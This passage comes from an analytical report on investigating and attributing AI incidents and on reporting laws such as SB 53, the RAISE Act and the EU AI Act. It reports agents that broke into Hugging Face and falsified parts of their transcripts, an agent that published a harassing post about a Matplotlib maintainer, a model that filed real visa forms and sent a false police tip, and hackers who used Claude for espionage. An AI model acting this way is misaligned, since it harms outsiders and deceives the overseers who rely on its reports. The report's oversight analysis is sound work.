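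Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators in the Hugging Face case, sees this as a general problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules. Without such rules, an evaluator who reports that an AI company's risks are low is mostly asking people to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra therefore wants more of the underlying evidence to be public.

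A harsher criticism is that evaluators such as METR are not independent enough to be trusted in this way. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the job.

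METR's published findings suggest that it does not simply protect the companies. It revealed that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, and that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had covered less than a third of the relevant activity. But METR had no authority to make the companies share evidence. If OpenAI had refused to provide the larger set of transcripts in August, METR could have complained publicly or withdrawn, but it still would not have seen them.

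### When a company has to disclose: Cruise

Companies can withhold important facts even when the law requires them to report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

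Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. It concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators and "let the video speak for itself", but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interfered. Nobody had pointed out the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators more than a plan to deceive them. Cruise paid for the report, so this judgement deserves some caution.

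The written record was clearer, because Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise's first account was incomplete, but because Cruise had a duty to report, the omission was an offence. The required report also gave investigators a dated document to compare with the video. Cruise had to deal with several agencies at once, and the California regulator discovered the omission by talking to another agency. A single outside evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement would have had nobody to compare information with.

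Regulatory pressure also led to a better explanation of the software's behaviour. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, which found that the car had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of staying where it was. The video alone could have established that the car dragged the woman, but not why it did so.

### When a court orders it: *Benavides v. Tesla*

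In US civil cases, a pre-trial process called discovery lets each side require the other to hand over relevant documents and allow experts to inspect physical evidence. Each side can also make witnesses answer questions under oath. A judge settles disputes about what is relevant and can penalise a party that disobeys an order.

Discovery was decisive in a case about Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

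The car had sent a detailed record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Police and the victims' lawyers asked for the data, but Tesla said for years that it could not find it. An expert working for the lawyers eventually recovered the deleted data from the car's Autopilot computer, along with evidence that Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla then found its own copy. The company denied deliberately hiding the data.

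The plaintiffs used the recovered data to show the jury what the car's system had detected before the crash. On 1 August 2025, the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Florida law required clear and convincing evidence for the punitive damages, instead of the balance of probabilities. Tesla said it would appeal.

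The power to compel evidence gave the plaintiffs in this case several advantages over the investigators at OpenAI. They chose their own questions, subject to a judge's ruling on relevance, while METR needed OpenAI's agreement on its questions. Their expert could examine the hardware without relying on Tesla to select the records. The plaintiffs also had no reason to soften their findings in the hope of being invited back.

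But discovery is slow and expensive. The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash, whereas METR and Redwood reported about six weeks after the break-in. Discovery also requires someone who has suffered a harm the law recognises and is willing to sue. If the parties settle, the evidence may never become public, and even if the case goes to trial, a judge can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential. METR's method also had the advantage that OpenAI's researchers spoke to the investigators as colleagues, which courts find hard to reproduce because employees preparing to testify usually speak through lawyers.

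In both car cases, a legal demand was not enough by itself. Cruise left the dragging out of a mandatory report, and Tesla said it could not find data that was on its servers. Evidence that the companies did not fully control exposed these gaps. For Cruise, it was another agency's knowledge of the dragging, and for Tesla, it was a computer inside a wrecked car.

When a model runs on its developer's servers, outside experts have no physical evidence to examine. Hugging Face could compare its logs with OpenAI's account because the agents had attacked its systems. Someone who received harmful advice from a chatbot usually has no such logs and would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to get them.

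## How can an incident be traced to a system, an operator and a cause?

Even a complete set of logs may not show who was using a model or what they had asked it to do. Attribution is easier to check if investigators divide it into links and look for separate evidence of each.

| Link | Useful evidence | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Output to AI | The provider's copy of the output; activity too fast or continuous for a person | People can imitate an AI system, and AI-written text can pass for a person's |
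| AI to model and version | Serving logs; a signed record of the version | The product's name differs from the model's, or the provider changed the model without notice |
| Model to operator | Account and payment records; server addresses | The account is anonymous, or someone stole the login details |
| Operator to instruction | Messages, system prompts, and configuration files with their edit history | The operator deleted them, or the agent rewrote them |
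| Behaviour to cause | Controlled replays; records of recent changes; training data | Several causes fit the same behaviour |
| Behaviour to harm | A transcript; a dated record of what the victim did next | Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise |

Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. If each of its six links is 90% likely to be right, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain is only about 53% likely to be right (0.9⁶). Readers could not tell from a single confidence level which link is weak.

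Few inquiries need all six links, and which ones they need depends on their purpose.

### When the product and the model have different makers

In June 2026, security researchers found an open directory on a server that hackers were using to attack government and financial systems in four countries. The directory held the hackers' scripts and operational logs, according to *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026). The hackers were running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that the logs showed a Chinese model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, did the reasoning. An investigator who had recovered only the Claude Code instruction file could easily have blamed Claude.

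In another case, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, could also identify the model because of a mistake on the attackers' side. An attacking agent started a file server in its own home directory, which exposed its session logs and configuration files. These showed that it had mainly used DeepSeek. In both cases, the victims' logs alone would probably not have been enough to identify the model.

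### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners. The account, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

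The crab and prawn emoji on the account's profile are weak evidence that an AI system was operating it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed to them in a commentary also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Users of OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, often display these emoji, but anyone can add them.

The account's activity is better evidence, because one person could hardly have produced it by hand. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into this stretch. Shambaugh collected its GitHub records using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had sent him, and the results appear in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

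Nobody outside knows which model the agent was using. The operator later said that it had switched between several models from different providers, so no company saw everything it did. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog guessed from the writing that the model was "Qwen K2 Instruct", which seems to combine the names of two Chinese companies' models.

To find out who ran the agent, Shambaugh asked anyone claiming it to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of its accounts. This is a good test because an impostor could send a key but not post it from the agent's account. The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes in a fourth post, also in the AI Incident Database. Shambaugh notes that the operator could publish on the agent's blog, which is similar evidence of control. But control of an account does not reveal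 its owner's name. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them.

**What had the operator told the agent to do?** The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described giving the agent only short replies, such as telling it to respond to people without asking first. This is the only first-hand account of the instructions, and one line of it, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", is literally an admission. The operator almost certainly left out the word "not", since the statements on either side are denials.

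The operator also released the agent's "soul" file, which OpenClaw uses to define an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right and not to "be an asshole", but none to attack anyone. An OpenClaw agent can edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. An investigator with the file but not its edit history therefore can't tell whether the operator or the agent wrote that line.

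Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI agent. The evidence against a human impostor is strong, but the evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack is much weaker. An agent could work for 59 hours in a row and write a post in a machine-like style whether or not someone had sent it a one-line order on the first night.

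The 75% figure therefore depends largely on what the operator said and on guesses about motive. For example, Shambaugh argues that a troll would probably not have had the agent publish an apology. The agent did comment that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident, but in the same comment it seemed to name itself as the person who had deployed it.

The agent's computer probably held better evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a forensic study of OpenClaw that sorted an agent's traces into five groups: context, configuration, execution, exchanges with the model, and scheduling. Any order to attack Shambaugh should have left a trace in the context or the exchanges with the model. But the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*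 (2026).

Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down and had asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. Both requests were reasonable, but a copy of the machine's disk would have been more useful than the account. The model providers may have kept parts of the exchange, but to request them an investigator would need to know which providers the operator had used.

Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. He is right about the danger, but the remedy depends on what caused the attack. If the operator ordered it, a person used a new tool to harass someone. If a fairly mild configuration file was enough to produce it, the developers of OpenClaw and of the models have a problem to fix.

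The same story led to a second AI incident that was much easier to attribute. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack and printed quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI systems, so he suspected that a chatbot had invented them. Ars Technica admitted that AI had produced the quotations, and a named reporter took responsibility.

### Anthropic's espionage report

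In the Matplotlib case, outsiders could see the public activity but had no records from the model's provider. The situation was almost the reverse when Anthropic announced on 13 November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic could read the hackers' exchanges with Claude, so it had strong evidence that Claude was involved. The dispute was over whether the hackers' accounts were linked to the Chinese state.

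Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes, mostly reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

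This percentage leaves out a lot of human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework that directed Claude, and that building it was the hardest part. Requests arrived at several per second, too fast for anyone to have typed them individually, but that speed doesn't show how much Claude added to what ordinary hacking software could do. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said the published details did not settle that question.

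Security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's report on an AI cyberattack. Companies that publish such reports usually include indicators of compromise, such as web domains, server addresses and hashes of malicious files, so that others can search their own networks for them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who found none of these in the report. Anthropic also did not name the hacking tools or explain why it blamed China. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the techniques in the report were all off-the-shelf and already detectable.

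Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. He also gave some reasons for blaming China:

- the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers;
- the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want;
- the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

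He said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. The overlap in infrastructure may be the best of these reasons, but its strength depends on whether anyone else used the same servers, which outsiders cannot judge. Office hours are easy to fake, and several other countries share China's time zone. The holiday narrows the list of possible countries a little more.

Some critics doubted the attribution. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would probably have built its own tool rather than use a closely monitored American one. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. This is possible, but they might simply have wanted the best model available.

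Private sharing helps the recipients defend themselves and may let them test the attribution, but the public does not learn whether they tested it or what they concluded. SC Media noted at the time that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the finding. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", but this adds little evidence if the entry is based on Anthropic's report.

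### How cyber investigators grade attribution

The Stack reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored. The security company Sophos, in Sophos' *Confidence assessment*, reserves that phrase for judgements based on consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps and a low potential for deception. Unit 42 has a more detailed system with three levels:

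1. An activity cluster is a set of related events, such as two break-ins that used the same malicious file. The investigators need not know who was responsible.
2. A temporary threat group is activity that they are confident comes from a single actor. They normally watch it for at least six months before using this label.
3. A named threat actor requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources.

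Unit 42 also grades each piece of evidence twice, from A to F for the reliability of its source and from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The grades can differ because a reliable source can still provide an unconfirmed claim. Records from the company's own monitoring start at A, but information gets a 1 only if independent sources confirm it.

By these rules, Anthropic's logs would probably rate A2 as evidence of what the hackers did with Claude, but they are weaker evidence of who employed the hackers. Anthropic published its findings less than two months after detecting the campaign in mid-September, short of Unit 42's usual six months. Unit 42 allows faster promotion when investigators have an exceptional amount of good data, and a near-complete record of the hackers' instructions might qualify. But Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the hackers' use of Claude,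 so its public evidence fits the label "suspected state-sponsored" better than "high confidence".

Anthropic now refers to the 2025 campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The report also includes indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage case and notes that Microsoft had published its own account of one of the methods involved, so outsiders have evidence to compare. Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. This weakens a traditional reason for suspecting a state.

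Governments are often no more open. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that when states publicly blamed someone for a cyberattack, they only occasionally cited technical evidence and rarely stated a level of confidence. A government may withhold evidence to protect an informant or to hide that it intercepted a call. Anthropic may have had similar reasons for withholding some evidence, but it could still have published a confidence level for each link.

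### Did the behaviour cause the harm?

An investigator may know the model, the user and every word they exchanged without knowing whether the exchange caused the harm. The usual starting point in law is the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Atherton and McGregor suggest a similar rough test to database editors.

A contributory cause is one of several that together produced a harm. Each may also be a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. In the Tempe crash, for example, the operator's inattention and the software's failure to brake could both be but-for causes, since either an alert operator or better software might have prevented the death. The but-for test works poorly when each cause would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither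 fire passes the test. In such cases, courts often ask instead whether each cause was a substantial factor in the harm.

These tests are especially hard to apply to suicide. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They had found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and they allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. All of these statements could be true, because a long transcript can contain both good and terrible advice.

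California uses the substantial factor test, but its standard jury instructions add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the but-for question usually still has to be answered. The answer depends on whether the alternative is that Raine had no chatbot, one that ended the conversation, or one that alerted an adult. A claim that the product was defective requires a comparison with a safer chatbot, rather than with none. A replay could show what a safer model would have written, but not what Raine would have done after reading it.

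Statistics could help in principle. Suppose a design flaw multiplies the risk of death by *R* among otherwise similar users. The share of deaths among users exposed to the flaw that would not have happened without it is then roughly

(*R* − 1) / *R*.

If *R* is 1.5, the share is 33%. It passes 50%, and so meets the balance of probabilities, only when *R* is above 2. Some US courts have used this rule of thumb in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals.

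*R* would be hard to estimate reliably for chatbots because people in distress seek them out. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These users' death rate would probably be above average even if every reply were perfect, so comparing them with other users would exaggerate the chatbot's effect.

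Details of an individual case can be more informative than an average. The complaint alleges that Raine wrote about leaving a sign for his family to find so that someone would stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If the transcript confirms this, it is good evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his death, because it discouraged a specific step that might have led to his rescue. The transcript would not establish whether he would have left the sign, whether anyone would have seen it in time, or whether he would have tried again.

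An investigator could therefore state with near certainty what ChatGPT wrote, find that it probably contributed to the suicide, and leave undetermined whether the suicide would have happened without it. A jury, however, has to decide for one side. Even if it found that ChatGPT was a factual cause, OpenAI might not be liable, because courts have traditionally treated suicide, with some exceptions, as an independent act that breaks the legal chain of causation.

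### Could technical labels repair the links?

**Agent identifiers** would mainly help connect an agent to its operator. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests with a cryptographic key, so a website can check that a request came from OpenAI's service. The website could then report misconduct to OpenAI, which can look up the account. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments require more reliable attribution of agents. Shambaugh also wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners.

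An identifier would have exposed Rathbun's operator only if GitHub had refused to admit agents without one. Even then, the operator could have claimed that a human was using the account. Identifiers can also point to the wrong person. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's API key, the secret code that lets its software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records would have led to the company whose key was stolen. Identifiers could also reduce privacy, and many people have good reasons to use software anonymously. A provider could partly address this by keeping customers' names secret unless a court orders their release.

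Watermarks would help show that an AI system produced a text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model slightly favours one of them. Ordinary text should draw about half its words from the favoured group. The probability that at least 140 out of 200 words would come from that group by chance is less than one in ten million. In a 20-word message, at least the same proportion would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

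Watermarks work poorly on short messages, and paraphrasing can remove them from long ones. Anyone running a downloadable model can usually switch the watermark off. Forgery is a more serious problem for investigators. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that for less than $50 they could learn enough about several watermarks to imitate or remove them more than 80% of the time. Someone could use this method to make a harmful text look like the work of a particular company's model.

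**Model fingerprints** would help identify the model and version. One technique, LLMmap, sends a chatbot a few chosen questions and compares its replies with those of known models. Its developers reported in 2024 that eight questions were enough to distinguish 42 versions with more than 95% accuracy. Fingerprints can also show that a service is not running the model it advertises. That year, Stanford researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed measurably from those of Meta's original models.

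These methods identify the model running during the test, which may not be the one that ran during the incident. They would also work poorly on an agent like Rathbun that switches models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention a different kind of fingerprint that shows whether one model derives from another. It could help trace a modified copy to its original developer, but that developer may have had nothing to do with the modification.

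Even if all three worked perfectly, none would show who wrote the line in Rathbun's soul file about not standing down. To find out, an investigator would need a dated history of the file's edits, stored where the agent could not change it. The file included an instruction for the agent to notify its user of any changes, but the operator still could not say when the line had appeared.

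## What do current laws require to be reported, kept and investigated?

Most of the records that attribution depends on, such as an agent's edit history, survive only if someone chooses to keep them or a law requires it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws on reporting AI incidents. These laws specify in some detail who must receive reports and by when, but they include much less about evidence.

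The state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models with the most computing power. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's AI Act contains two duties, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) addresses only one of them. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

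| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm | "Critical safety incident", with key terms close to California's | "Serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases |
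| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| Evidence to keep | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | The same | Documentation of the incident, for no stated period | System logs, for at least six months |
| Investigation | No new power for the state | Office may require follow-up reports | AI Office can demand information and evaluate the model | Provider must investigate and cooperate |
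| Publicity | Reports secret; yearly summary from 2027 | Reports secret; yearly summary from 2028 | Confidential | Confidential |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Partly in doubt |

California and New York both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. California's ordinary deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait until it is sure. This low standard of proof suits a report meant to start an inquiry.

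The start date for Article 73 is less certain. The European Commission gave August 2026, but in November 2025 it also proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, in some cases to August 2028. The postponement would leave Article 73 with little to apply to until those rules take effect.

Illinois's SB 315 is the newest of the state laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it as enacted. It requires frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities and to undergo annual independent audits, the first of which cannot be due before January 2027.

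### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

California officials said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). They were clearly right about three of the law's four categories of reportable incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. The third category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

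The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of their transcripts, so OpenAI arguably had something to report. But the deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's test measured hacking rather than deception, so the exception for evaluations probably did not apply. Whether the deception increased catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion, and the Institute for Law & AI objects in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers cannot make this judgement with confidence.

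The public also does not know whether OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the research model that ran most of the agents. If it used fewer, SB 53 did not cover that model. The officials' conclusion is reasonable, but another official could have read the deception clause the other way.

If OpenAI had not reported, it would have risked only a small penalty under California's SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

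New York's law had not yet taken effect in July, so it could not have applied. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators aligned some of the law's key definitions with California's, so a similar break-in next year might fall below New York's threshold too. LawAI cites assessments that US state laws in general may be ill-equipped for such events.

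OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, before legislators added the rules on models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI considers only harm to property plausible in this case, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. If so, OpenAI had no duty to report.

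The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Both its guidelines and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither document binds courts. Under the code, signatories should submit a first report within five days of learning of such a breach.

A second uncertainty is whether the AI Act covers the research model's part in the incident, because the act mainly covers models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release this one. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the act, including the research model's part. This reading is sensible, since a report that left out the research model, the main attacker, would be nearly useless, but no court has ruled on it.

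The AI Office could not fine providers of general-purpose models in July, because that power began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same as Latham & Watkins give for breaches of Article 73. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

OpenAI's notification is therefore weak evidence that the EU duty works. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report this incident. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

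### How California responded

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, the governor signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which directs officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one at OpenAI. On 18 November, the governor's office announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). An executive order cannot change a statute, so the existing threshold stays in force until the legislature amends it.

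Two days earlier, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he alleges a lack of safeguards led to the break-in. The suit may produce more evidence than a report under SB 53 would have, because the state can use discovery to obtain transcripts and internal messages that the Office of Emergency Services has no special power to demand. But that evidence may take years to emerge, as it did in the Tesla case.

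### The forensic gap

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not settle what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. SB 53's text supports this. A report needs only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

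SB 53 requires a developer that blacks out part of a safety document before publishing it to keep the full version for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* reproduces almost the same rule for New York. Neither rule covers logs or transcripts. A company that deletes logs after 30 days could report an incident on day 15 and delete the logs two weeks later without violating SB 53.

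Other rules narrow the gap. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence. New York's office may require follow-up reports, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, and could use this power to ask for a proper technical account. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice promise to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. Illinois's audits might reveal that a company keeps poor records, but auditors cannot recover transcripts that the company has already deleted.

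LawAI proposes that California require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. This requirement would help only if the evidence still existed when the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the four break-ins its models carried out during security tests. If it had kept transcripts for only 30 days, they would have been deleted about six months before the discovery triggered a duty to preserve them.

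A useful law would therefore need a minimum period for keeping ordinary records and a longer one for records of known incidents. The minimum for ordinary records is more controversial because it affects users' privacy. Legislators could limit it to agents that can act on outside systems, and to tests and internal use, where most of the recent break-ins began and where longer retention would affect few members of the public.

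### Twenty visa applications

Congress has not passed a general duty to report AI incidents, so the federal government mostly depends on companies to come forward. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model in a test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

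None of the laws above clearly required Anthropic to report this. Nobody was hurt, and the applications damaged no property. The State Department can check the disclosure by comparing the 20 applications with its own records. Those records cannot show whether the model acted without instructions, so outsiders depend on Anthropic's transcripts for that.

Reporting deadlines don't limit how long a company takes to detect an incident, as another of Anthropic's disclosures shows. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would not have started until late September. LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents would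 address the delay before detection.

The White House reacted to the disclosures within days. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and to repair the damage promptly. It then assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for doing so. The demand is broader than SB 53 because it also covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but a task force's statement does not carry the penalties of a statute.

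In the same week as Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an outsider caused the behaviour, for example by planting hidden instructions.

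By this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face would easily qualify, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident too. One practical difficulty is that a company has to know why an agent misbehaved before it can classify the event, and an investigator may need weeks to rule out a planted instruction. It would be safer to report first and correct the classification later.

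The practices also go further on evidence than any of the three state laws. They include preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause, writing an after-action report and strengthening controls before restarting the system. They cover near misses as well. The practices are voluntary, but otherwise close to what LaRoche finds missing from state law.

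The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Large developers would also need an annual independent audit. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that neither a revised version nor two rival proposals had become law by 4 December.

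### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI made seven recommendations in September for closing these gaps. Existing rules already contain parts of most of them:

| Recommendation | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | The voluntary federal practices cover them; SB 53 mostly requires harm |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | SB 53 covers internal use; the EU's coverage of unreleased models is uncertain |
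| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | None; Illinois requires a yearly audit |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | None in SB 53 |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The EU's six-month rule for high-risk systems' logs; the voluntary federal practices |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | In the EU, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
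| Make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share lessons across the industry | New York's office may require follow-up reports |

A requirement to report near misses should be fairly easy to add. LawAI suggests listing events a company can observe, such as a model escaping its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, and requiring reports whether or not harm results. A developer would then not have to guess how much catastrophic risk an event demonstrated. For example, it would have to report the Hugging Face break-in immediately on discovery, and could argue about its severity later.

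Independent investigation and safe harbours are harder. Each could fail in a way that leaves the public worse informed than before.

### Who would investigate, and which incidents?

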